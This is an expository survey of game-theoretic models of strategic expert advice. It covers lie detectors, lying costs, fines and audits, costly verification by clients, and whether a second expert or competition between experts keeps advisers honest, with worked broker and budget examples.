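The result also depends on how the client interprets unexpected messages. Min and Ederer note that Dziuda and Salas need two assumptions about this, as well as a special environment, to get a single informative equilibrium. To see why some such assumption is necessary, suppose every broker says "100%" and the client ignores it. A flag reveals only that the right share is not exactly 100%. A broker who finds 90% would like to say so, but a suspicious client could take the unexpected figure for an undetected lie, and then no broker has a reason to stop saying "100%". Shaver rules this out by assuming that the client believes an unexpected claim, as if the broker had revealed the truth by accident. That seems reasonable for a client who has no particular history with the broker, but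 less so for one who has heard many inflated figures.

Monitoring no longer deters lying if it reveals the right share itself, rather than only whether the broker lied. A liar who is caught then gets the same investment as an honest broker, so the broker risks nothing by lying. Sadakane and Tam conclude that a client who pays for each check does better with a lie detector than with an auditor who uncovers the truth at the same price. When the checks are free and equally frequent, the client in the example above still does better with the auditor, because the extra information helps the client more than the loss of honesty hurts. With an auditor at q = 1/2, the broker's advice is worthless, but the audits halve the client's loss to 0.042, compared with 0.059 under the detector.

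### When lying costs the expert something

Experts may also be worse off for telling lies that nobody detects. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives three reasons why lying can hurt the expert: random audits may lead to penalties, falsifying figures takes work, and some people simply dislike lying. In his model, the expert's loss grows at an increasing rate as the claim moves further from the truth.

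Suppose the original fund broker, who wants the client to invest b = 12 points too much, also faces a lying cost of k times the squared exaggeration. If claims have no upper or lower limit, there is an equilibrium in which the broker always exaggerates by b/k. With k = 1, a broker who finds 40% says "52%", and the client subtracts 12 points, learns the true figure and invests 40%. If the client applied the same discount but there were no lying cost, the broker would say "64%" to get 52% invested. The broker stops at 52% because a larger exaggeration would add more to the lying cost than the extra investment is worth to the broker.

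The broker would be better off if both sides could agree to use words literally, because the broker now bears the cost of a lie that fools no one. But if the broker said "40%", the client would expect exaggeration and invest 28%. Kartik suggests this may be why brokerage analysts inflate their recommendations of companies that their firm also does business with.

When the scale has a maximum, the client can decode only some claims, because a broker who finds 95% cannot say "107%". Kartik shows that experts with low states still reveal them through inflated claims, while those with high states crowd together on the highest claims, where the client can't tell them apart. This crowding nearly vanishes when k is very large, but some always remains. When k is close to zero, experts with most states crowd together, and claims are extremely inflated.

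In the models discussed so far, a larger penalty for false statements helps the client. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) shows that it can hurt the client when the rules prescribe an imprecise report. In the paper's model, the prescribed report equals the expert's information plus an error that the expert can see, as when a reporting formula overrates one particular fund. The expert faces one penalty for departing from the prescribed report (a "lying cost") and another for leaving the decision-maker with a wrong belief (a "deception cost").

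A numerical example shows the trade-off. Suppose the expert knows the state exactly, the error in the language varies as much as the state does, and both costs are 1. In the model's solution, the expert filters out enough of the error that 28% of the decision-maker's original uncertainty (the variance) remains, and exaggerates by an average of 0.62 standard deviations of the state. If the lying cost rises to 4, the average exaggeration falls to 0.13, but 44% of the uncertainty remains because the expert follows the formula more closely, including its errors. The decision-maker can subtract a predictable exaggeration but not an unknown error, so the higher lying cost makes the advice worse. The practical difficulty is that a court or regulator can compare a statement with a formula far more easily than it can establish what a client was led to believe.

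### Fines and random audits

A flag by itself hurts an expert only by changing what the decision-maker does next. That can be enough to deter the fund broker, but deterring a broker with a bad share requires a penalty.

Let g be the gain from a lie that gets through, and F the penalty for one that doesn't. Lying doesn't pay if (1 − q)g ≤ qF, which is the same as

g ≤ q(g + F).

For advice to be honest, the gain from lying must be no larger than the detection probability times everything the liar loses when caught, including the gain itself. At q = 1/4, the minimum fine is again three times the broker's fee. If the fee is $1,000, the fine must be at least $9,000 when the detector catches 10% of lies, and at least $99,000 when it catches 1%.

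Balbuzanov derives the same condition for the fund broker. If the broker loses an extra F for each detected lie, full honesty is possible whenever q is at least b²/(b² + F). The client can then invest nothing after any flag, so full honesty no longer requires the strange belief about low claims or an upper limit on q.

Checking costs money and fining does not, so the cheapest policy would be a tiny chance of an enormous fine if the broker could pay any amount. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) traces this argument to the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, and rules out such fines by assuming that nobody can pay more than they own. If the broker can pay at most $5,000, the condition requires q to be at least 1/6. Huge fines also penalize honest brokers when the detector makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 10% of lies but also flags 1% of true statements. The fine must then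 be $10,000 instead of $9,000, and an honest broker pays an average of $100 per statement, a tenth of the fee.

If checks are expensive, it matters which reports are checked. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) started this line of work by studying contracts that specify in advance which reports trigger a check. In the standard example, a lender inspects a borrower's books only when the borrower reports being unable to repay in full. Border and Sobel allow random checks. Their main example is a tax collector who doesn't know how much a taxpayer owns.

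In one scheme that meets their conditions for efficient auditing, people have $100, $200 or $300. Those who report $100 pay $100, and the collector audits 60% of them. Those who report $200 pay $200, but the collector audits 20% of them and refunds the $200 if the report was true. Those who report $300 pay $220 and never face an audit. The collector takes everything from anyone caught lying.

The richest taxpayer keeps $80 by being honest. Reporting $200 would save $100 four times in five, and reporting $100 would save $200 two times in five, so each lie is also worth $80 on average. The audits are just frequent enough that lying gains the taxpayer nothing. Without them, everyone would report $100, and the collector could get no more than $100 from anyone.

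The audit probability falls as reported wealth rises because taxpayers are tempted to report too little. If a broker is tempted to recommend buying too much, the same logic would mean checking the recommendations that earn the largest commissions and not checking advice against buying. Border and Sobel assume that people care only about their average payoff. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png's *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) extends the analysis to people who dislike risk, and random audits remain the best policy.

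The monitor must now be able to commit to a policy, which the expert has been unable to do throughout. If the scheme works, every report is true and the collector knows it. An audit then costs money, cannot uncover a lie and may require a refund, so a collector free to skip it would do so. Taxpayers who expected that would start to lie. Border and Sobel assume that the collector keeps to the announced policy.

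This also makes the number of lies caught a poor measure of a monitor's value. The weak detector caught some of the committed share broker's lies but was of no value to the client. With a large enough fine, the same detector would be very valuable because it would deter the broker from lying, and it would then have no lies to catch.

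## What happens when the decision-maker must choose whether to check?

The lie detectors discussed so far worked automatically and took none of the client's time or money. Checking usually takes one or the other, and the client decides whether to do it after hearing the advice. A client who expects honest advice has no reason to check it, but a broker who anticipates this has no reason to be honest.

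### Why both sides randomise

Take the share broker without commitment. One share in three is good, the client gets 1 for a right decision, and the broker earns a fee of 1 on each sale. After hearing "good", the client can pay 0.1 to find out whether it is true. A broker caught lying pays a fine equal to the fee. Suppose the broker either reports every share honestly or calls every share "good", and the client either trusts every recommendation or checks every one. The average payoffs per share are:

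| | Client trusts "good" | Client checks "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Broker is honest | client 1.00, broker 0.33 | client 0.97, broker 0.33 |
| Broker always says "good" | client 0.33, broker 1.00 | client 0.90, broker −0.33 |

In every cell, one side would do better by switching. If the broker is honest, the client saves money by trusting. If the client trusts, the broker does better by lying. The client then does better by checking, and once the client checks, the broker does better by being honest. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In its only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

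A check is worth 0.1 to the client when one recommendation in ten is a lie. That happens when the broker lies about one in every 18 bad shares, since he also recommends the nine good shares that come with them. The broker earns nothing on average from a lie if the client checks half of all recommendations, because the fee and the fine are then equally likely. Mistakes and checks together cost the client the equivalent of one mistake for every 27 shares, which leaves a payoff of 0.963.

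If the fine triples, the client needs to check only a quarter of recommendations to keep the broker indifferent. But the broker lies as often as before, because the lying rate depends on the price of a check, and the client's payoff stays at 0.963. At the original fine, halving the price of a check roughly halves the lying and leaves the checking rate at one half.

If the client could commit to checking slightly more than half of all recommendations, the broker would never lie and the client's payoff would rise to about 0.983. A larger fine would then help too, because the client could promise fewer checks. Like Border and Sobel's tax collector, the client would find it hard to keep this promise once every report was honest. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification* (2026), Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh study a decision-maker who fixes the probability of checking after seeing the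 expert's reporting rule but before hearing the report. This decision-maker does better than one who cannot check at all.

Without a fine, a broker with a bad share loses nothing by lying, so the client has to check every recommendation to keep the broker from gaining. Shaver finds the same pattern in a model with three states and no fines. As the cost of checking approaches zero, the client checks almost every claim, but the expert with the worst news still lies. If that expert stopped, the client would stop checking, and the expert would again gain by lying.

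### Which claims are worth checking

Sadakane and Tam study an expert who always wants a higher action, like the fund broker who earns commission on every dollar. As before, the right share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the client's loss is the square of the error. The client can pay c to learn whether a claim is true, but the check doesn't reveal the right share, and the expert isn't fined for a false claim.

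One of their examples sets c at 25/288, or about 0.087. Brokers who find that the right share is 50% or more say "at least half", and so do those who find that it is less than 25%. Brokers who find a share in between truthfully say "between a quarter and a half", and the client invests 37.5% without ever checking. After "at least half", the client invests 54% without a check, 75% if a check confirms the claim and 12.5% if it exposes a lie.

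If the broker cares only about the average investment, the client has to check the claim "at least half" 40% of the time. A broker who finds 40% and lies then gets an investment of 54% when the client doesn't check and 12.5% when the client does. This averages 37.5%, the same as the broker would get by telling the truth. A third of the brokers who say "at least half" are lying, which is just enough to make checking worthwhile.

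This client sometimes pays more for a check than the 0.083 that a client who knew nothing would lose on average. Paying that much is rational because brokers with very bad funds lie and say "at least half", as brokers with very good funds do. The client is therefore more uncertain after hearing the claim than before hearing it. The arrangement still reduces the client's average loss, from 0.083 to 0.078, because brokers with middling funds identify themselves.

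Sadakane and Tam also find the best equilibrium for the client. The brokers with the best funds now state exact figures, and each figure has its own liar, with the worst brokers making the highest claims. Middling brokers still make a vague claim, and the range it covers has length 2√c. The client's expected loss, including the cost of checks, is

(2√c)³/12 + c(1 − 2√c).

At c = 0.04, this comes to 0.029. Brokers who find less than about 7% lie, those who find between 7% and 47% make the vague claim, and those who find more tell the exact truth. The client checks a claim of 72% about 60% of the time and a claim of 100% about 71% of the time, again assuming that the broker cares only about the average. Checking to tell the middle group of brokers apart isn't worthwhile, because their funds are too similar.

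In this equilibrium, each check is worth exactly what it costs, so the client would do equally well by secretly never checking, as long as the brokers still expected checks. The entire fall in the loss, from 0.083 to 0.029, therefore comes from brokers changing their advice because they might be checked. Checks would be worth more than they cost only if more brokers lied.

The client must also have some initial suspicion for checks to occur. If the client already expects a very high right share, a liar can gain only by joining a group that is almost entirely honest, so checking that group isn't worth the money. For any distribution of right shares, Sadakane and Tam show that checks can occur only if c is below 1/4 and the average right share is below ½ + √(¼ − c). This limit on the average is about 96% when c = 0.04 and 80% when c = 0.16.

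### Why it can be better not to learn the truth

Suppose the client could pay the same price to learn the right share itself. Sadakane and Tam show that the client then checks every claim if the price is below 0.083 and checks no claims if it is above that. At c = 0.04, the client's loss equals the price, 0.04, compared with 0.029 for the lie detector.

The client cannot leave the middling brokers unchecked in this case. If it did, it would invest according to the group's average. Brokers with above-average funds would prefer an investment based on the truth, so they would leave the group by making a claim that the client checks. That would lower the average and lead the next-best brokers to leave too, until nobody was left. With the lie detector, a middling broker who makes a high claim risks looking like one of the worst, so the middling brokers stay in the group and the client doesn't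 have to pay to check them.

The advantage of the lie detector is (4/3)c^1.5 when the cost of a check, c, is below 0.083, so it shrinks quickly as c falls, to 0.0013 at c = 0.01. But the two kinds of check rarely cost the same. Sadakane and Tam give the example of a politician who cites a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Anyone patient enough can read the report and see whether the politician quoted it correctly, but working out how fast emissions need to fall takes much more work.

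At c = 0.04, a broker who finds 40% gets an investment of 27% by making the vague middle claim, and would rather say "40%" and be believed. Sadakane and Tam prevent this by assuming that the client attributes any unexpected claim to a broker with the worst possible fund. If the client believes unexpected claims instead, as Shaver assumes, the vague middle claim can't be sustained. Except in a knife-edge case, whenever some brokers make a claim truthfully, others make it falsely, and the client sometimes checks it. In Shaver's model, the expert also doesn't know the client's checking cost. Because the client checks when that cost happens to be low, it gains from the checks themselves as well as from deterrence.

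### When informing people costs the expert money

A check can also help the expert. A client who plans to refuse a share after hearing bad news about it may check, find that the share is good, and buy it. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) studies an expert who takes this into account. The expert commits to a public reporting rule, as in Bayesian persuasion, and many clients hear the same report. Each client then decides whether to pay a private cost to learn the truth. These costs are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, so a lower maximum means cheaper checks.

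The expert in this model also has to pay to inform people, for instance by running tests or trials. The cost is κ times the variance of the beliefs that the report produces, so a report that moves beliefs further costs more. Without checks or this cost, the share broker's best rule was to call every good share and half of the bad ones "good". That rule produces a variance of 1/18, so at κ = 2.2 the broker pays 12% of a fee per client to use it.

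Suppose every client has a threshold of 1/2 and a third of shares are good. If the highest checking cost falls from 0.67 to 0.50, Lukyanov and Safaryan's formulas give these results:

| κ | Expert's report before | Expert's report after | Client's payoff | Expert's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "good" is right 58% of the time | "good" is right 71% of the time | 0.833 → 0.902 | 0.423 → 0.391 |
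| 2.2 | "good" is right 50% of the time | none | 0.792 → 0.778 | 0.294 → 0.222 |
| 10 | almost uninformative | none | 0.751 → 0.778 | 0.167 → 0.222 |

When informing people is free, cheaper checks make the expert more honest. A client who hears "good" but is only 58% sure that the share is good is now likely to check, and 42% of those checks would lose the expert a sale. The expert therefore calls fewer bad shares "good", so that more clients buy without checking.

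At κ = 2.2, the expert stops reporting. When the share is equally likely to be good or bad, a check is worth 0.5 to the client, and after the change no client's cost of checking exceeds that. Everyone who hears "good" would therefore check, and the expert would sell only good shares, one for every three clients. If the expert says nothing, two-thirds of clients check without a report, and a third of those find a good share and buy it, which makes two sales for every nine clients. Reporting would add one sale for every nine clients, or 0.111 fees per client, but would cost 0.122.

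Clients now check more often, 67% of the time instead of 50%, but they know less. The fraction who end up certain that the share is good falls from 25% to 22%, and the fraction certain it is bad falls from 58% to 44%. Right decisions fall from 92% to 89%. Clients spend slightly less on checks, but the saving doesn't make up for the extra mistakes. If the expert had kept the old report, the cheaper checks would have raised the client's payoff by 0.042, but the loss of that report lowers it by 0.056.

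A smaller reduction in the highest checking cost, to 0.56, would leave the expert's report unchanged and raise the client's payoff to 0.817. The harm begins when the cost falls far enough that the expert starts to withhold information.

Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that a case like this one exists whenever fewer than half of shares are good, and that it persists when clients' thresholds differ slightly. But their proof covers this particular example only for values of κ between 2 and 2.5, where the old rule costs the expert between 11% and 14% of a fee per client. When κ is below 2, cheaper checks always help clients who share a threshold of 1/2. At κ = 10, the expert was saying so little that clients had almost nothing to lose. The expert also gains there, because the clients' own discoveries replace persuasion that was hardly worth paying for.

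The pattern also depends on how much clients differ. If their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, checks create exactly as many sales as they prevent, so the expert provides no information at any positive κ. When clients differ less, Lukyanov and Safaryan find that lowering κ can increase disclosure when κ is low, reduce it when κ is intermediate, and increase it again when κ is high.

An expert's silence matters less if clients share what they find. Suppose each finding has some fixed chance of reaching everyone. As the audience grows, the expert eventually reports nothing and each client's probability of checking falls towards zero, but someone almost always checks and passes on the result. Nearly everyone learns the truth, though only a small share of clients check. This wouldn't work if each finding reached only a few acquaintances.

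### Why other models reach a more cheerful answer

In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková and Montes (2021) model an expert who can inform a client for free. The client can also do any amount of research, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. They find that the client never does any, because the expert can put whatever the client would have learned into the report at no cost, which leaves the client no reason to look further.

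The possibility of research still matters a great deal. In their main example, the price is λ times the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Applied to the share, their conditions imply that a client buys without further research only if the probability that the share is good is at least

1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)).

At λ = 1 the client has to be 73% sure, so the broker can call only 18% of bad shares "good", compared with 50% if the client cannot do research. The client's payoff is 0.877. If research becomes half as expensive, the client has to be 88% sure, the broker can call only 7% of bad shares "good", and the client's payoff rises to 0.955. Matysková and Montes prove that with two states and two actions, cheaper research never hurts the client if the expert can gain from persuasion.

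When the client has more actions to choose from, the option to do research can leave the client less well informed. In the paper's counterexample, the expert and the client agree on the direction of a bet, but a client who is sure of the direction will bet more than the cautious expert wants. If the client cannot do research, the expert lets the client become 87.5% sure, the highest level at which the client still makes a moderate bet. At that level the client is indifferent between a moderate bet and a large one, and would do research if it were possible. To prevent this at λ = 15, the expert has to stop at 84.4%. If research becomes easy enough, the client will bet heavily whatever the expert does, so the expert reveals everything.

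*Information Design with Costly State Verification* (Lily Ling Yang, 2024) also makes disclosure free, but the client can use only one fixed check, which either reveals the exact quality or fails. In one example, an online platform wants to sell products priced at 0.6 whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If customers cannot check, the platform recommends everything above 0.2. Those products have an average quality of 0.6, so customers buy all of them and gain nothing on average. If customers can pay 0.01 for a check that works 90% of the time, the platform recommends only products above 0.34. It tells customers to buy immediately if the quality is between 0.50 and 0.92, and leaves them to check the rest, which are a mixture of the best and worst recommended products.

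Customers do check in this model, unlike in Matysková and Montes's. The best products make the mixture credible enough that customers whose checks fail still buy, even though two-thirds of it is worth less than the price. The platform's sales fall from 80% to 52% of products, and customers now gain. In the version of the paper published in 2026, as Lukyanov and Safaryan describe it, making checks cheaper or more reliable never benefits the expert, and when all qualities are equally likely, it never reduces the chance of a correct final decision.

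The main difference between these results and Lukyanov and Safaryan's is whether informing people takes effort from the expert. If it takes none, the expert responds to the threat of checks by making recommendations more convincing, whereas an expert who has to put in effort may leave the work to the clients. But the outcome can be bad even when informing people is effortless. Matysková and Montes point to a 2020 paper by Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, in which a client faces two possible states, chooses between two actions, and can buy only one fixed, imperfect test. Even there, the client may prefer to have only a worse test available, because the expert can tailor the report to the test's limitations.

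## Does a second expert keep the first one honest?

A client can ask a second broker the same question instead of checking the first broker's claim. The second broker also has a stake in the client's decision, so they may lie too. Two biased experts can still give honest advice if each one's report limits what the other can gain by lying.

### Following the lower figure

Suppose two fund brokers know the right share of a client's money to invest, but the first wants the client to invest 12 percentage points too much and the second 20. They report at the same time, and the client follows the lower figure. If the right share is 40% and the second broker says so, the first gains nothing by saying 52%, because the client still invests 40%. Saying less than 40% would only reduce the investment. The same is true for the second broker, so both can tell the truth. The client's expected loss is then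 zero, compared with 0.035 with the first broker alone. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, credit this observation to Vijay Krishna and John Morgan.

The arrangement is fragile because the brokers lose nothing by exaggerating. If the first broker says "52%" and the second says "40%", the client invests 40%, just as if both had been honest. If the second broker's figure is higher than 40%, the first does better by saying "52%" than by being honest. Honesty is therefore as good as exaggerating only if a broker is sure that the other will be honest. If both say "52%", both do better than if both had told the truth, and neither can gain by changing their figure alone. Battaglini (1999), in an early draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, points out that experts who could meet beforehand would have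 every reason to agree to do this.

Mistakes can also prevent honest reporting. Suppose everyone knows that each broker occasionally misreads the fund and gets a random figure. A client who expects honesty and hears "40%" and "52%" will conclude that one broker is mistaken, with either equally likely to be wrong. The client does best to invest 46%, halfway between the two. But then a broker who finds 40% can say "64%" and get 52%. Battaglini shows that even a tiny probability of such mistakes rules out truthful reporting by both experts. Meyer and colleagues apply a milder test, requiring only that small mistakes in the reports lead to small mistakes in the decision. Following the lower figure passes that test, but only because they assume that nobody anticipates the mistakes.

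If the second broker instead wants the client to invest 12 points too little, the client can no longer rely on the lower figure. When the first says "52%" and the second says "40%", either the first has exaggerated or the second has understated. To deter both lies, the client would have to invest at least 64% or at most 28%, well outside the range of the two reports. Battaglini shows that such responses can support full honesty as long as the two biases add up to no more than half the scale, here 50 points. He doesn't claim that the responses are plausible, and it is hard to see why a client who hears "40%" and "52%" would conclude that the answer is 64%.

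### When the second expert hears the first

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study two experts who speak in turn, so the second hears what the first has said. They find that full revelation is impossible in this setup, whichever way the experts are biased.

If both brokers want more investment, the second can repeat the first one's lie. Suppose the right share is 40% and the first broker says "52%". Under the lower-figure rule, if the second broker also says "52%", the client will invest that much, which the second broker prefers to 40%. Krishna and Morgan find that, in this setting, a client who consults two experts biased in the same direction never does better than by asking only one of them.

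A second broker with the opposite bias doesn't want to confirm an exaggeration. Suppose this broker wants a figure 12 points too low. Suppose also that the client sets a rule that when the first broker names 24% or more, the second can either accept that figure or name one at least 24 points lower, which the client will then follow.

If the right share is 40%, the second broker would like the client to invest 28%. When the first broker truthfully says "40%", accepting leaves the investment 12 points too high for the second broker. The smallest permitted objection, "16%", would leave it 12 points too low, so the second broker gains nothing by objecting. But if the first broker says "52%", the second can object with "28%" and get exactly what they want. The lie cuts the investment from 40% to 28%, so the first broker does better by telling the truth.

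No objection is possible near the bottom of the scale because, for example, no figure lies 24 points below 15%. For these low shares, the first broker says only "below 24%", and the client invests 12%. The client's expected loss is 0.24³/12, or about 0.001, compared with 0.035 when the first broker advises alone. The second broker never objects, so the client learns nothing from them directly. The whole improvement comes from the first broker changing their advice because the second broker is there.

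Krishna and Morgan also show that a debate with a chance of rebuttal can restore full revelation. In this example, the first broker still says "below 24%" when that is true, but the second broker then names an exact figure. The first broker can accept that figure or object, and after an objection the client invests 24 percentage points more than the figure. Suppose the right share is 15%. If the second broker says "10%", the first, who would like 27%, objects because 34% is closer to that than 10% is. The client then invests 34% instead of the 15% that the truth would have brought, which is worse for the second broker, who wanted a low investment.

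The first broker has no reason to say "below 24%" falsely either. If the right share were 50%, the second broker would reply "14%", the first would object, and the client would invest 38%, the share the second broker likes best.

These rules work only if the client knows the experts' biases quite precisely. If the second broker's bias were 15 points instead of 12, that broker would object even to a truthful "40%", and the client would wrongly accept the objection and invest only 16%.

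### Asking each expert a different question

In the published version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002), Battaglini shows that when a decision involves more than one number, as many do, two biased experts can usually reveal everything, because the decision-maker can ask each expert about a matter on which that expert and the decision-maker agree.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, give the example of a government that divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military. Suppose the best split of a $100 million budget is $30 million for education, $50 million for the military and $20 million for healthcare. The left-wing analyst wants $40 million for education but agrees about the military.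 The right-wing analyst wants $60 million for the military but agrees about education.

The government asks the left-wing analyst only about the military and the right-wing analyst only about education, and gives the rest of the budget to healthcare. The left-wing analyst can't affect education spending and wants the same military spending as the government, so the analyst tells the truth. The analyst would still do so if they wanted $60 million for education.

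Real biases rarely line up so neatly with budget items. Suppose the left-wing analyst also wants to cut the military to $45 million. The government can still ask this analyst for the military figure, but it now asks the right-wing analyst how much more education should get than half the military's budget. The true answer is $5 million. If the left-wing analyst understates the military's needs by $2 million, the government also takes $1 million from education. With squared losses, the analyst loses more on education than they gain on the military. Questions like these exist whenever the two biases do not lie along the same line, however large the biases are.

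Each answer determines a separate part of the decision, so the two reports never contradict each other, and occasional mistakes don't undermine the arrangement as they did with a single number. The arrangement also resists collusion when losses are squared. In the simple version of the budget, both analysts would prefer $35 million for education and $55 million for the military to the best budget. But if they agree to report those numbers and the right-wing analyst says "35", the left-wing analyst does better by going back to "50" for the military. The right-wing analyst has the same reason to cheat, so neither analyst would stick to the agreement.

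When the government's options are limited, the experts' reports may again contradict each other. Suppose the best budget is $60 million for education and $35 million for the military. If the left-wing analyst says "50" for the military, the two figures exceed the whole budget. To deter this, the government can threaten to spend everything on healthcare, which neither analyst ever prefers to the best budget. Meyer and colleagues prove that whenever some response can keep both experts honest, a mild one can too. In this example, each analyst would report both figures, and the government would take the lower figure for each item. But Ambrus and Takahashi show that full revelation is impossible when biases are large and the experts have no worst outcome in common.

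### When the experts choose what to find out

The experts in the models so far knew the answer from the start, but in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021), two experts with identical interests first choose what to investigate. The decision-maker sees which tests they choose but not the results, which the experts report privately. Neither expert can commit to honest reporting. If they choose the same test, they see the same result, so conflicting reports prove that at least one of them has lied. This comparison of reports is called cross-verification.

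The paper's main example has two possible states, and the decision-maker starts with a 45% probability that the second is the true one. The experts' favourite test has two equally likely results, one lowering this probability to 30% and the other raising it to 60%. The decision-maker would take one action at 30% and a different one at 60%. An expert advising alone would lie about either result, because after each one the expert prefers the action the decision-maker would take after the other.

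With two experts, the decision-maker believes reports that match. If the reports conflict, the decision-maker knows that someone has lied but not who, and so can't punish only the liar or tell whether the right probability is 30% or 60%. Instead, the decision-maker settles on a probability of 40%, at which two other actions are equally good, and chooses between them at random. Whatever the test showed, both experts like this less than the action that honest reports would have led to, so each is honest as long as the other is.

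Atakan and colleagues prove that a response of this kind always exists for the test that experts with commitment would choose, but it may not exist for other tests. In the same example, the experts could not credibly report a test that revealed the state exactly, because the decision-maker's best action in each state is the one the experts like least.

Adding a second share broker can benefit the brokers themselves, because a single broker could not sell a share without commitment. Suppose two brokers, who both earn a fee if the client buys, run the same test, which comes out "good" for every good share and for half of the bad ones. The client buys if both brokers report "good" and otherwise refuses. After a bad result, neither broker can bring about a sale alone, and after a good result, neither wants to prevent one, so both report honestly.

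The client now buys two times in three, as with a broker who has full commitment, but makes the right decision only two times in three, no more often than with no advice. Cross-verification has stopped all the lying, but the brokers get the entire benefit. Choosing tests that the client can compare gives them credibility that neither had alone.

The client does better in another equilibrium, where both brokers run a test that reveals whether the share is good because the client would ignore them if they ran any other. They sell one share in three, which is better than selling none, and the client is always right. Atakan and colleagues show that if the experts could gain from persuasion, for almost every starting belief there is also an equilibrium in which the decision-maker gains from cross-verification. But the model doesn't imply that the experts will settle on that equilibrium. A client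 who wants more information than the brokers' preferred test provides probably has to influence what they investigate, since comparing their answers only ensures that they report their results honestly.

A second expert helps no one when the conflict of interest is so complete that experts could not gain from persuasion at any starting belief. Any change in the decision-maker's action then benefits an expert who lies, so the decision-maker has no way to deter lying by responding to mismatched reports.

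The two experts don't have to be equally biased for this to work. The second expert's interests can lie anywhere between the first expert's and the decision-maker's. They can also report at different times, provided that the second doesn't learn what the first said. A client with two brokers who lean the same way should therefore prevent them from hearing each other's advice. The debate between opposed brokers, by contrast, worked only because each heard the other.

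### Rivals who commit to publishing their evidence

Experts who commit to publishing whatever their tests show cannot lie, but they can still choose uninformative tests. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) ask when competition between such experts gives the decision-maker more information.

Suppose a second firm earns a fee each time the client declines a share. Out of 36 shares, 12 are good. A seller acting alone would recommend 24, half of them good, and the client would buy them all. But the rival can publish evidence that one of the 24 is good. Only 11 of the other 23 are then good, which is less than half, so the client refuses all 23. The seller could have avoided this by exposing one more bad share, which would have left 11 good ones out of 22. The rival would then want to identify another good share. One firm or the other gains by revealing more until everything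 is public, and the client then makes the right decision every time instead of two times in three.

This result holds because an expert can add to the public evidence but cannot remove what others have published, as Gentzkow and Kamenica explain in a companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016). A second seller of the same share would add nothing, because the first seller's test already suits them both.

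Competition can also reduce information. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two drug companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better one only if it is more likely than not to work well. Each company can either reveal which consumers its own drug suits or reveal nothing. Their shares of all consumers are:

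| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If only the second company reveals, it wins the demanding consumers whom its drug suits, who make up 10% of the market. But among those who always buy something, four in five learn that its drug doesn't suit them and go to the first company. Each company does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would reveal everything and sell more in total.

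The outcome changes if each company can also run trials of its rival's drug. Each would like to publish the results, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that this kind of ability is crucial. Competition is guaranteed to produce at least as much information as collusion, whatever the experts want, only if each expert alone could move from the current outcome to any more informative one that all of them could produce together. They call such an environment "Blackwell-connected". A client choosing between two brokers should therefore learn more if each can examine the other's fund.

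The result assumes that publishing is free, the experts move simultaneously, and the client can take in everything they publish. If tests are expensive, each expert may leave the testing to the others. If the experts take turns, one may withhold evidence it would otherwise publish because it fears what the others would publish in reply.

The decision-maker may need to hear from only one expert. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), several experts commit to tests, and the decision-maker chooses one expert to deal with. If the experts are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences, the decision-maker gets the whole benefit of the information in every equilibrium.

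### What a useful second opinion requires

A decision-maker can check one expert against another only if the experts have related information. When each expert holds a distinct piece of the answer, their reports can differ without anyone having lied. Feddersen and Gradwohl, in *Decentralized Advice*, find that such experts tell a single decision-maker nothing, although they may reveal everything when there are several decision-makers. But two experts who know exactly the same things have less information to offer than two who know different things. Atakan and colleagues suggest that anyone who appoints a committee faces this tradeoff, and that the experts would rather hold overlapping information.

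Most real experts fall in between, with separate and imperfect evidence on the same question. *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, a later article by Battaglini, finds that full revelation is then impossible, but advice can come close to it when there are very many experts or their evidence is very precise.

Having more experts doesn't always help, however, if they all disagree with the decision-maker in the same way. Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, considers shareholders who advise a manager on an acquisition through a non-binding vote. Each shareholder has a rough indication of how profitable the acquisition would be. Everyone wants a very profitable acquisition and no one wants a very unprofitable one, but only the manager wants one with middling prospects, perhaps to run a bigger company.

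A shareholder's vote matters only if it tips the manager's decision. If thousands of shareholders voted according to their evidence, a very profitable acquisition would win far more votes than the manager required. A shareholder whose vote was decisive could therefore infer that the prospects were middling or bad, and would vote no regardless of their own evidence. Chen proves that as the number of shareholders grows, each vote must convey almost no information, and that even an unlimited number of votes cannot fully inform the manager. If the manager and shareholders disagree moderately about how much doubt is acceptable, even a tiny chance of middling prospects can destroy communication that would otherwise have been complete. The manager could avoid this by committing in advance to choose at random between two voting rules, but managers who ask for advice usually make no such commitment.

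Differing interests also make collusion harder. The two share brokers who run the same test could simply agree to say "good" after every bad result. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement, because once one broker says "good", the other can earn the fee only by saying it too. *Monotonic Cheap Talk* (Lu 2018) finds equilibria for several experts that can withstand collusion, but the advice in them takes the form of ranges and is always far from full revelation.

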